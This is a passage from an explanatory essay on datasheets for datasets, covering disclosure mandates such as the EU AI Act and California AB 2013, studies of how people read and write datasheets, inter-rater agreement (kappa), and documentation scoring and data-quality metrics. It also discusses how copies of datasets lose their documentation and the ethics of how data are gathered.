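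These duties do not apply yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also lets smaller companies use a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The Commission may limit some requirements where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. A start-up selling diagnostic software may therefore have to disclose less than the annex lists.

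### Public summaries of training data

Two other laws require public information, but much less of it. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content. Open Future's *Sufficiently detailed?* (2024), a think tank's proposal for the official template, describes this summary as an overview of the data sources, including public and private databases, with some narrative explanation. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The Commission began enforcing it a year later.

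California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). These include the types of data, how developers acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. The law doesn't require developers to report ethical review, labelling errors, workers' pay or which groups of people the data represent.

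The difference in scale matters even more, because a datasheet describes one dataset, whereas each of these summaries may cover everything that went into a model. OpenAI's California disclosure, as Orr describes it, refers to publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A collection of patient records could fall under several of those headings without anyone being able to tell. A model that only classifies chest scans would normally fall outside both laws, because it is neither general-purpose nor generative.

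### US rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates many medical AI systems as devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers describe where their data came from, which patients they included, how experts determined the correct answers and how they kept the test data separate. These recommendations overlap heavily with Healthsheet. But guidance is not binding, and the public usually sees only a summary of what manufacturers submit to the agency.

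From January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supplied. They included the criteria for including patients in the training data, how well those patients represented the population, and how relevant the data were to where staff would use the tool. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement.

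### Do mandates hide the decisions that matter?

Orr argues that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would not make its developers accountable, because it wouldn't explain why they included some data and left out other data. People build datasets by trial and error, making many small decisions. The documentation then presents this work as a tidy sequence, so readers can't see that anyone could have decided differently. For example, AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers, but outsiders don't know what determines which pages the crawlers visit. Research suggests that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

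The film-review datasheet supports part of Orr's criticism, because its account of a random sample hid the decision to balance the two groups. But Orr's examples mostly show that companies have disclosed too little, not that fuller disclosure would fail. Many readers need only the facts. For example, someone who knows that nearly all the saliva samples came from people with autism can test a model for that problem without knowing why the researchers used saliva. The criticism also applies less to datasheets than to the two public summaries, because a creator who writes a datasheet during the project has less to reconstruct afterwards.

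The best argument for mandates is that developers often benefit from disclosing little. A datasheet takes time to write, and a frank answer can help someone sue. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have given AI developers a reason to disclose less. A company that volunteers details bears this risk alone, while a law puts its competitors in the same position. xAI is challenging the California law in court, arguing that it would reveal trade secrets and compel speech. It lost in March 2026 and is appealing, which suggests that at least one developer expects the law to have some effect.

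Even a vague mandatory disclosure is useful to outsiders. Orr can criticise OpenAI's summary because the law made the company publish one, and legislators can tighten the law's wording. But biologists' experience with MIAME shows that a mandate can disappoint when nobody enforces it.

Spot checks would be a quick way to avoid repeating that. The NeurIPS track received 987 submissions in 2023. If the organisers had picked one in 20 at random and had a trained assessor spend an hour on each, the checks would have taken about 50 hours, and no author could have been sure of avoiding one.

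## Does a datasheet change what people do?

Gebru and colleagues hoped that datasheets would help people choose suitable datasets and encourage dataset creators to reflect on their work. One small experiment suggests that readers given a datasheet may be more likely to raise an ethical problem without being asked. The evidence on people who write datasheets comes mostly from interviews, which found that they often answered a datasheet's questions without seeing why the questions mattered. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 papers with empirical findings, and found limited evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes.

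### An experiment with readers

In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (University of Maryland), Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning practitioners and students a fictional job for a national chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces in its shops and then identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each participant got a description of the job and 171 photographs. Boyd presented the photographs as a random sample from a larger dataset but had chosen them so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people.

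Eleven randomly chosen participants also got a datasheet. Boyd wrote it using Gebru and colleagues' questions and the real dataset's documentation, but changed some details. According to the datasheet, the website the photographs came from was heavily male and white, and the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to the photographs' publication.

Participants spent about 25 minutes planning their approach while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues. This separated participants who raised an issue on their own from those who did so only when asked.

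| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Of the people with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without one. Boyd reports no significance test, but Fisher's exact test gives about a 22% chance of a gap at least this large if datasheets had no effect. A study would need roughly 40 to 50 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

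The details make it more plausible that the datasheet helped. Four of the seven were reading it when they first raised an issue. The other three were looking at the photographs or the job description, which everyone had, as were all four who raised an issue without a datasheet. Some of the datasheet passages that prompted concern were purely factual. One participant read that the photographs came from a photo-sharing site, wondered about the mix of people who used it, and then worried about bias.

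But the experiment was an easy test in some ways. The job was full of ethical problems, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing. The datasheet also pointed out two of the problems. Even so, about as many people mentioned the skew in the photographs unprompted with a datasheet (five) as without one (four). The results are weak evidence about less obvious flaws, such as saliva samples that come mostly from one group of patients. A datasheet might matter more there, because nobody could guess the problem from the files, but readers might also overlook the relevant line.

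The measure also misses any problem that someone notices but doesn't mention, and Boyd acknowledges that participants without a datasheet may have thought such problems fell outside the task. Boyd also coded the sessions from recordings that showed who had a datasheet. According to the dissertation's summary, people with datasheets noticed issues "earlier", but this can only mean during the task rather than in the interview, because Boyd considered the exact timings too uncertain to report.

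Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet without being prompted. Three of them remarked on its length and left it, then came back when they had questions about the data. The participants were paid volunteers with a researcher listening, so people at work may be less diligent.

All 12 people without a datasheet also named at least one issue by the end of the interview, five of them only after the direct question. Boyd suggests that just asking technologists about ethical issues could help a lot. That would take far less work than answering 50 questions, but it works only for problems that people can see or guess, and they can't tell from a photograph whether its subject agreed to be in the dataset.

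### Did noticing lead to action?

There is little evidence that the datasheet changed what participants did. They described what they would do next, but the experiment ended before anyone had to train a model or turn down the job.

All four people who suggested replacing the dataset had a datasheet. Boyd thinks knowing more about the data may have given them the confidence to reject it. This is the closest the experiment came to measuring dataset choice, but it was one of many kinds of suggestion Boyd could have compared. At least one of the four also seems to have had the technical reason that footage from the shops would match the cameras better. The only person who considered stopping the project had no datasheet.

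Many participants worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about them. More had ideas for correcting the skew in the photographs, but they disagreed about the goal. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Two participants considered darkening light-skinned faces, and the one without a datasheet planned to automate this, while the one with a datasheet decided it was probably not a great idea.

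Boyd published a paper on the experiment in 2021. According to Winecoff and Bogen's summary, people in both groups struggled to come up with concrete plans.

A datasheet can also reassure people too easily. One participant took its existence as a sign that somebody had already discussed the concerns about the data. This person then read it critically and found several more problems, but a reader in a hurry might not have looked further. Another participant joked through the answers on confidentiality and on identifying individuals, repeatedly saying that they didn't matter for the task, but admitted to starting to feel uncomfortable on reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's effect on the people in it. An answer of "N/A", as in the film-review datasheet, would probably not have caused this discomfort.

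Two experiments from 2025 tested related tools. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI use with a long report. On average, people with the card completed their tasks, which included writing emails, faster and better. Developers gave the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59, though some participants wanted the report's depth. This is a good reason to put a summary at the top of a long datasheet. The experiment doesn't show whether having a datasheet is better than having none, because everyone had a document and the documents described uses of AI, not datasets.

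Lin, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking dataset discovery with DataScout*, had 12 people try a new tool for finding datasets and two ordinary kinds of search. People used the new tool's features to get feedback on their searches and to understand what was available. The study compared search tools, so it can't separate the effect of good documentation from that of a good search tool. Neither experiment measured whether people with a datasheet pick a more suitable dataset or train a more accurate model.

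### What happens when people write one?

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 people at one large technology company. Two members of the research team had also helped write "Datasheets for Datasets". The researchers interviewed each participant, asked them to fill in a 15-page form with the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again.

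Participants mostly thought documentation was useful. They expected it to preserve knowledge when colleagues left, help new staff and make datasets easier to find. Some also said the questions had made them think, and one had started considering how they applied to other datasets.

But participants didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, meaning AI development that takes fairness, privacy and safety seriously, until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. One of these participants had trained to be their team's contact for responsible AI. Participants were much more interested in whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset than in whether using it was a good idea. When asked which tasks the dataset should not be used for, five answered with some version of "no", and others listed only legal or policy restrictions. One objected to speculating about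 harm at all, because people could abuse any data.

Heger and colleagues also found that only one of the 11 datasheets they analysed was consistently detailed. Many participants answered the first part of a question but ignored the request for a description, which Gebru and colleagues had added to prevent such brief answers. When people didn't know an answer, they usually left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague to confirm anything. Staff who prepared the raw data struggled with questions about labelling, and those who trained models struggled with questions about collection. A complete datasheet would have needed both groups, just as a clinical one needs both clinical and computational staff.

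Heger and colleagues warn that their study is not an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions without adapting it, although Gebru and colleagues recommend doing so, and left out the guidance on when to answer each question. Ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that keep growing, which the questions suit least, although the researchers had wanted fixed ones. Participants did the exercise without pay and on top of their normal work, so some may have put in less effort than they would for a real release.

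More importantly, people answered only once, mostly about data that already existed. The study therefore can't show whether a team that reads the questions before collecting data makes different choices. The best example of such an effect is still the Google team that changed its biographies dataset while writing a data card.

From the interviews, Heger and colleagues drew up seven requirements for future forms.

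| Requirement | Problem behind it |
|---|---|
| Explain the link to responsible AI | People missed it until prompted |
| Make the form practical | People saw it as time taken from more valued work |
| Adapt it to the context | Many questions didn't suit internal or growing datasets |
| Automate simple tasks but not responsibility | People wanted automation, which could remove the need to think |
| State who the readers are | People wrote for themselves and left terms unexplained |
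| Standardise the documents and keep them in one place | Information was scattered across wikis, slides, emails and code |
| Build the form into existing tools | People expected to forget a separate document or let it go out of date |

The first requirement would be easy to try. If a hospital reports that its data identify ethnic groups, the next question on the form could be whether a model might work less well for the smallest group, with a link to instructions for testing this. Two of the other requirements are hard to meet together, because a form that every team adapts is harder to standardise. A short set of questions for everyone, with extra ones that appear only when relevant, would be a reasonable compromise. Heger and colleagues planned to revise their template along these lines, but they did not test whether a form that met the seven requirements would produce better answers.

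### Who does the work, and who benefits?

Gebru and colleagues admit that datasheets "will necessarily impose overhead on dataset creators". They point out that a datasheet may save creators from answering the same questions repeatedly. They believe the benefits to the field outweigh the overhead, but they give no figures for either.

Most of the people in Heger and colleagues' study spent between half an hour and three hours on the form. The person who gave the detailed answers spent five or six hours, but only one or two of those went on the questions themselves, and the rest went on noting where the company already recorded the information. Because most of the datasheets weren't good, these times are a poor guide to how long a good datasheet takes. The Bridge2AI diabetes team's Healthsheet took more than two months.

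The costs and benefits also fall on different people. Suppose that a team spends 20 hours on a datasheet, as one of Google's teams did on its data card. (The other figures are invented.) Fifty other teams use the dataset, and the datasheet saves each of them two hours of investigation. It also saves the creators from answering one 15-minute question from each team, or 12.5 hours in all:

- everyone together: 100 + 12.5 − 20 = 92.5 hours saved
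- the creators alone: 12.5 − 20 = −7.5, or 7.5 hours lost

Datasheets are clearly worth writing, but the people who have to write them lose more than they gain by doing so. One of Heger and colleagues' participants said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

Interviews by the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and others to develop good practice, suggest that this problem is widespread. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners about all kinds of machine-learning documentation, including model cards. Twelve worked at AI platform companies, eight at big technology companies and four at consulting firms.

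Some engineers said documentation didn't count towards their performance reviews or promotion, and they would rather build things. A start-up founder called it a "luxury". Consultants depended on their clients, and some clients told them not to prioritise documentation. Others described practical obstacles, such as having to ask several people about a single column of data, or finding that the only person who understood a model had left. Questions about future misuse were especially hard to answer, as they were in Heger and colleagues' study.

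All 24 participants in Chang and Custis's study already worked on documentation in some way, so the sample probably has a higher share of enthusiasts than the field as a whole, which makes their complaints more convincing. They also reported benefits, such as fewer repeated mistakes and more trust from customers, but these reports are weaker evidence because Chang and Custis didn't measure any of the benefits.

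Creators have some reasons of their own to write a datasheet. One of Heger and colleagues' participants wanted it to "keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted". Another hoped it would make engineers less afraid of being disciplined for using the wrong data. One team had started writing its own short datasheets after somebody developed a model with a dataset whose origins nobody had recorded. A datasheet may not prevent interruptions, however, because the first participant also complained that colleagues glance at a documentation page and then book a meeting to ask about it.

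Employers can add stronger incentives. The practitioners in Chang and Custis' study described companies that wouldn't launch a product until its documentation was ready, or that made writing it a task in the project plan. One engineer found completing such a task rewarding in itself. These rules ensure that people write something, but what they write may not be good. Winecoff and Bogen report that staff under time pressure sometimes leave questions unanswered, and that people who are mainly trying to comply with a policy may miss problems it doesn't mention.

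An employee of a large technology company described a more promising arrangement, in which meetings focus on the documents. Staff there write carefully because colleagues from other departments will read the text and may ask questions. A hospital could similarly have the doctors who will use a model go through the datasheet with the people who prepared the data before anyone trains the model.

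## Does a datasheet show that the data are good?

Someone who cites a datasheet as proof that data are good could mean that the datasheet is complete, that its answers are true, or that the data suit a particular task. None of these claims implies the next.

Suppose a hospital answers all 50 datasheet questions about its chest scans and states that two radiologists labelled every scan. If one of them actually left halfway through and the other labelled the rest alone, the datasheet is complete but wrong. Even after the hospital corrects the mistake and every answer is true, the data may not suit another clinic. If the hospital took all the scans at the bedside with patients lying down, a model trained on those scans may give poor results at a clinic that scans people standing up, because the heart and lungs look different in the two positions.

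Gaps don't prove that the data are bad, either. The labels may be excellent even if nobody recorded who wrote them.

Completeness is the easiest of the three to check, because it requires only the datasheet. Checking whether the answers are correct requires the data files or the project's records, and checking suitability requires data from the place where people will use the model. This helps explain why so many audits, including the VIDS audit of medical images, score documentation but don't check whether the labels are accurate.

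### What agreement between labellers shows

A true answer can also sound better than it is. "Two radiologists agreed on 90% of the scans" seems reassuring, but consider this invented set of 100 scans:

| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pneumonia | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reader A: no pneumonia | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The readers agreed on 90 scans, but both thought 88 of those were clear. At least one reader saw pneumonia in 12 scans, and both saw it in only two of them.

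A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance. If each reader had picked seven scans at random, the expected agreement would be:

0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.87

Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

(0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reader had instead seen pneumonia in 50 scans, with 45 in common, they would still have agreed on 90% of the scans, but kappa would have been 0.80.

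Kappa therefore depends partly on how common each answer is, and a low value doesn't prove that the readers were careless. A datasheet should include the whole table, which takes up four lines. Kappa measures only how well the readers agree with each other, so even a high value can't reveal a mistake that both of them make. Finding such a mistake would take an independent test, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour.

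### A low figure in a well-documented collection

In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru reported an audit of datasets for training and testing how language models handle harmful content (*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*). They examined 25 "slices", each the Hausa, Swahili or French part of one dataset. They compared what the datasets' creators had written with the detailed tables in the creators' papers and, where possible, with the released files.

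Some descriptions were wrong. The paper for one benchmark described 986 Hausa prompts, but the release contained 300. Another project's documentation listed 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that didn't exist. Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that only one person rated each slice and that they didn't measure agreement between raters, but whether a folder exists depends little on a rater's judgement.

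Only six of the 25 slices had a figure for agreement between labellers in that language. The lowest was a kappa of 0.13, for the Kenyan part of XtremeSpeech, a collection of 20,297 social-media passages. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) asked local fact-checkers in four countries to collect hostile posts and label them as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. They also published a full data statement, and Onuoha and colleagues call the collection's documentation "otherwise exemplary".

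The data statement gives the number of labellers in each country but not how well they agreed. Those figures are in a separate appendix:

| Country | Passages given the same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 85.9% | 0.08 |
| Germany | 68.2% | 0.35 |
| India | 39.6% | 0.11 |
| Kenya | 58.1% | 0.13 |
| All four | 63.0% | 0.23 |

Brazil has the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. About 93% of its passages are labelled derogatory, so two people could agree most of the time just by always choosing that label, as with the clear scans above. The overall kappa of 0.23 is correct, but it makes the German labels look worse than they are and the other three sets look better.

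A datasheet has the same weakness, because its creators normally answer each question once for the whole dataset. If they pool scans from ten hospitals, they should report agreement for each hospital and for each patient group large enough to measure it.

Onuoha and colleagues make a similar mistake themselves. They count 0.13 as a figure for Swahili, although it covers all the Kenyan passages. Only 8% of those are purely in Swahili and more than half are entirely in English, so the figure doesn't show how well the labellers agreed on Swahili.

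It is also unclear why agreement was so low. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, arguing that trained local people couldn't apply them consistently. This has some support from Kenya, where Maronikolakis and colleagues report that the two labellers disagreed over whether powerful ethnic groups counted as minorities. But the way they measured agreement may also have lowered it. The second labeller saw only the text, although a passage counts as dangerous only if, among other things, the speaker has a lot of influence over the audience. Someone deciding whether to use the labels would want to know which explanation is right, and can't tell from kappa alone.

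### Scoring the documentation

Chicco, Fabris and Jurman (2025), in *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, argue that a datasheet has too many questions for creators to answer carefully and for users to find what they need. Their Venus score for biomedical datasets has ten questions, each worth up to one point:

- the dataset's origin, context and purpose
- data protection and licence
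- devices, medical centres and dates of collection
- the meaning of each variable and its values
- patient groups, such as those defined by age, sex or ancestry
- likely errors
- noise, such as electrical interference in a heart recording
- cleaning and labelling
- a peer-reviewed paper about the data
- unrestricted access and a permanent identifier

They chose the topics mainly from the data requirements of the European Union's AI Act. By their count, the score covers 20 of the 57 entries in the published datasheet, but their table lists two entries twice, so it includes only 18. They deliberately left out maintenance, so an unmaintained dataset can still score ten.

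To try out the score, two of the researchers rated 12 well-known datasets using the datasets' web pages and main papers. Their independent ratings had a correlation of 0.66, which rose to 0.96 after they discussed their differences. The higher correlation reflects the consensus they reached, and another pair might have reached a different one.

Total scores ranged from 2.7, for a set of Turkish patient records, to 8.1, for gene-activity data on lung cancer. Only five datasets scored above 6. Most scored well for explaining their purpose and the meaning of their variables, but the average score was 0.18 for likely errors and 0.16 for noise. Creators wrote least about what might be wrong with their data, so a user who needs to know about errors would probably have to ask them.

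The name is misleading, though, because the score rates what people wrote about the data. A collection of heart recordings got 0.9 for errors and a full point for noise because its creators had described the disturbances in detail. A cleaner dataset with no such description would get zero on both. Creators who made up a convincing account of their errors would also score well, since scoring doesn't involve testing the data.

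Some of the points have little to do with quality. A hospital that restricts access to protect its patients should lose marks on the last question, although the restriction doesn't make its scans worse. But Chicco and colleagues gave the intensive-care database MIMIC-III a full point there, even though its users must take a course and sign an agreement. A drug dataset that only requires registration got 0.75. They also gave MIMIC-III a full point for devices, centres and dates, although they found "just a mention" of a device.

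Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective and that a low score may only mean the information is hard to find. They also warn against choosing a dataset by its score alone, because users still have to judge whether the data represent their own setting. The ten questions make a good checklist for a creator about to release a dataset. The total score is less useful, because a dataset with no information on errors or noise could still get 8 out of 10.

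### Measuring the data instead

Another approach is to calculate quality from the data. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards body, defines 18 metrics and gives formulas for them. They can be grouped by what a tester needs in addition to the data:

| Metrics | What the tester also needs |
|---|---|
| Completeness, coverage, redundancy, uniqueness | Which values and categories should be there, and what counts as a duplicate |
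| Accuracy, label quality, measurement bias | True values or labels checked by experts |
| Consistency, integrity, precision, reliability | The rules, formats and ranges that the values should follow |
| Availability, timeliness | Expected update times and system logs |
| Lineage, traceability | Records of where the data came from and how people processed them |
| Anonymity, confidentiality, representation bias | Which details are sensitive or could identify someone, and which groups to compare |

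ETSI tried its metrics on two public datasets, neither of them medical, and the results are less conclusive than Diego Lopez, chair of the ETSI committee responsible, suggests. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, quotes him as saying that the metrics give "quantitative evidence as to whether a dataset is fit for its intended purpose".

One dataset contains simulated sensor readings from 100 jet engines. It scored 100% for accuracy because all 192 readings checked, from one temperature sensor, fell within three standard deviations of their average. This test can catch a sudden spike, but if the sensor had read 50 degrees too high throughout, the average would also have been 50 degrees higher and the score would still have been 100%.

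ETSI also gives the expected range for this sensor as 640–645°C in one place and 640–645°R (degrees Rankine) in another. A temperature of 642°R is only about 84°C. The formula gives the same score either way, but the difference would matter a great deal to an engineer. The dataset lost points for unclear units in ETSI's own traceability test, so better documentation would have helped the people doing the measuring.

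The other dataset describes 32,561 people from a 1994 US census database, and developers use it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset scored 100% for label quality. ETSI had no tax records to compare the labels with, so it checked the 153 people whose capital gains alone exceeded $50,000, and all of them had the high-income label. Those people account for less than 0.5% of the labels, and theirs were the easiest to get right.

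The bias result is also easy to misread. About 11% of the women and 31% of the men have the high-income label, a ratio of 0.36. ETSI notes that people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of potential bias, but the gap could be an accurate record of what people earned in 1994. The ratio also doesn't show that only 33% of the people in the dataset are women. For racial groups, the dataset scored 100% on coverage because all five expected categories were present, and it would have scored the same if one of them had contained only one person.

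Other results are more reliable. ETSI found that 4,262 of 455,854 values were missing, which makes the dataset 99.1% complete. Software can count missing values far more reliably than a person can estimate them, but only if it is programmed to recognize them. This dataset marks each one with a question mark, so a program that counted only blank cells would have found none.

ETSI similarly concludes that assessing data quality is "not a mechanical process" and that many metrics depend on information from outside the dataset. Markovic reports that the group behind the metrics has built a tool that scores any dataset against all 18 metrics. For many datasets, someone will first have to supply the rules, true values and processing history. A good datasheet can provide some of these.

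### When copies lose their documentation

Even a complete and accurate datasheet doesn't help if it doesn't reach the person using the data. People often download a public dataset and repost it elsewhere, sometimes without the files that explain it. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez et al., 2024) examined medical image datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face and found duplicates, vague licences and missing metadata. Many of the datasets had no permanent identifier.

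Suppose a hospital releases 5,000 scans of 2,000 patients, with a table linking each scan to its patient. Someone reposts only the images, in one folder named "pneumonia" and another named "normal". A developer who finds the copy splits the images at random into training and test sets, so many patients end up in both. The model gets a high score partly by recognising patients from the training set. The hospital warned about this in its datasheet, which the developer has never seen. If the hospital later corrects 200 labels, the copy will still have the old ones.

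Chicco and colleagues point out that datasets can remain available on other sites after their creators withdraw them, and recommend getting data from the creators' official release.

Kaggle's usability rating is little help in spotting a poor copy. Kaggle doesn't publish the rating's weights, so Chicco and colleagues estimated them by comparing datasets that lacked only one item. They then used the weights to predict the ratings of five other datasets correctly. By their estimate, stating where the data came from accounts for 5.9% of the rating, the same as adding a cover picture. A copy with no stated source could therefore still get about 9.4 out of 10.

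Creators can make this problem less likely by including the datasheet and a permanent link to the original in the data download, but anyone who reposts the images can leave both out.

### When a datasheet tells a user what to test

Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to give people enough information to choose a dataset well, so defenders can reply that a datasheet was never supposed to certify the data. A good answer in a datasheet shows users where to look for problems. For instance, if a genomic datasheet records which samples were saliva and which were blood, a user can test a model on each type separately.

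This is a good reply when the answer is specific and the user can check it. In the invented datasheet above, a radiologist found that software had got 8% of the labels wrong. A hospital using those data could ask its own radiologists to relabel 200 of the scans. If they found 16 errors, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 13%, which is consistent with the datasheet. If they found 60, the hospital would have good reason to distrust the labels, and perhaps the datasheet's other answers too.

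Readers can check some of a datasheet's answers in a minute by opening the data file. ETSI describes the type of employer in the census data as a "continuous feature", meaning a quantity such as age or weight, but the column contains words such as "Private" and "State-gov".

The reply is weaker when the user can't run the test. For example, a developer may want to compare ethnic groups but have only the public Bridge2AI diabetes data. In other cases, such as the incomes in the census data, the user has nothing to test the data against. And a user can't learn from a datasheet about a problem that its writer didn't know about, such as a scanner that had drifted out of adjustment.

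Whatever a datasheet contains, a user needs new data to check whether the dataset suits their purpose. A clinic that wants to use a pneumonia model should first test it on scans of its own patients, labeled by its own doctors. The datasheet can help the clinic decide which patients to include by showing which groups were rare in the original data, such as children or people scanned standing up.

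## Does a datasheet show that the data were gathered and used ethically?

A datasheet can record how a dataset's creators handled consent, notice, withdrawal, pay and ethical review, but someone else has to judge whether they handled these well. A datasheet is a poorer guide to whether people use the data ethically, because the creators write most of it before anyone else has the data.

### What the ethical questions can reveal

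These questions are most useful when the answers must include evidence. Gebru and colleagues request the wording of any consent, the text of any notice, a link to the means of withdrawing consent, and documents from any ethical review. Suppose a hospital's consent form promised that only its own staff would use patients' scans. A company that reads this wording in the datasheet will know that it needs new permission, even if the hospital overlooked the problem.

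But even a full and true answer leaves something out.

| Topic | What a good answer can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What the creators told people, and how | Whether people saw it |
| Consent | The exact wording people agreed to | What they understood, and whether they felt free to refuse |
| Withdrawal | Whom to contact | Whether anyone deletes the records, including from copies |
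| Pay | The rate | Whether workers can live on it, and who set it |
| Ethical review | Which committee approved the project | Whether it considered later uses |

Gebru and colleagues conceded that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias or harm. They also warned in their 2020 draft that a datasheet was not meant as "verification or proof" of a dataset's composition, but dropped that warning from the published version.

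The draft also compared datasheets with the safeguards for clinical trials. Before a US drug trial starts, participants have to give consent, and a review board and the Food and Drug Administration have to examine the drug's safety and the trial's design. Either body can stop the trial. A datasheet is a much weaker safeguard because nobody has to approve it before a dataset's creators start collecting data. The draft conceded that creators who assemble data from websites may be unable to ask for consent. They can disclose this in a datasheet and release the data anyway.

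### Creators report on themselves

A team that collected recordings without permission has little reason to admit it in a datasheet, since leaving the consent question blank usually does the team less harm than answering "no".

The best evidence on what creators report comes from *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), which lists 143 indicators of ethical and trustworthy practice. Each indicator is a question about a dataset's documentation, such as whether it mentions that people gave consent. The possible answers are "not applicable", "no", "yes", and "yes with evidence or justification". The last answer would apply to a datasheet that reproduced its consent form.

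They examined the papers, datasheets and websites for 114 datasets that include human voices. A voice can reveal a person's identity and state of health, so consent matters much as it does for medical data. They grouped the 143 indicators into categories and gave a dataset credit for a whole category if it met any one indicator in it. Consent has nine indicators, so a dataset with a single relevant statement got credit for the whole consent category.

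The results were poor even with this generous marking. Only one ethical category, covering ownership, licensing and attribution, had any information for more than half the datasets, and naming a licence was enough to count. Just over half of the datasets that relied on crowdworkers or volunteers mentioned compensation, mostly just whether people received any. Very few datasets of any kind reported an independent ethical review.

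Coverage of ethical topics depended heavily on how the data were collected. Creators who recruited people directly or through crowdsourcing were more likely to cover these topics. Information about consent and privacy was largely missing for datasets scraped from the web or derived from older datasets. Most of the datasets with over 1,000 hours of recordings were also scraped. But Common Voice has more than 30,000 hours from volunteers, so a large speech dataset can be built from people who agreed to contribute.

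Hutiri and colleagues scored the documentation of datasets, not how the data were gathered and used, so their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that many widely used datasets "do not meet minimum ethical standards". They warn that a "yes" doesn't confirm that a dataset meets an ethical standard and that a "no" means only that information is missing. Several of the derived datasets, for example, come from LibriVox, whose volunteers record audiobooks for the public domain. Those volunteers agreed to publication, whether or not a later dataset's paper mentions it, though they may not have expected anyone to train speech software on their voices.

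The wording of the indicators is another problem. The answer to "Does the document mention that data subjects provided consent?" is "no" both when creators admit that nobody consented and when they don't mention consent at all. An audit meant to encourage openness should score these two cases differently.

Outsiders can sometimes find what a dataset's creators leave out. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) describes audits of two large image collections, ImageNet and Tiny Images, that examined the pictures and labels themselves. The audit of Tiny Images led to its withdrawal. These audits were possible because outsiders could get the images, but they usually can't get hospital records.

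### Who decides what goes into the document?

Gebru and colleagues suggested that dataset creators consult anthropologists and sociologists, but none of the 50 questions is about what the people in the data, or the workers who labelled the data, think of the project.

Miceli, Yang and colleagues argue in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (2021) that the questions also miss the power relations that shape data. They spent several weeks observing two companies that collect and label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed young people from slums, and the other, in Sofia, worked with refugees from the Middle East. The researchers also conducted 30 interviews with workers, managers and engineers, including some at other companies.

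In one project, a client that makes identification software ordered photographs of faces from five ethnic groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The founder of the Bulgarian company thought it "very debatable" whether five categories could cover everyone in the world, but the company collected the photographs as ordered. An ordinary datasheet would list the five groups and the number of people in each. Miceli and colleagues would also want readers to know that the client chose the groups to suit a product, and that neither the workers nor the people photographed had a say. Orr criticized documentation for hiding decisions, and this adds the question of who could object to them.

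They call the missing element reflexivity, meaning that everyone involved examines how their position and assumptions affect the data. This is hard to turn into a form, but parts of it are practical. A hospital could state who wrote the labelling instructions, whether labellers could challenge them, and what happened when they did. These details could matter for accuracy as well as ethics. If labellers lose pay whenever a supervisor rejects an answer, they may guess what the supervisor wants instead of reporting that a scan is unclear.

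The fieldwork also shows why companies rarely record such things. Clients treated details of their products as confidential. On a one-off job of 80 hours, documentation could take 20 hours, which the client might not pay for. When the researchers asked an intern at the Bulgarian company what would lead to more transparent documentation, the intern answered, "If the customer demands it," but had never heard of a customer doing so.

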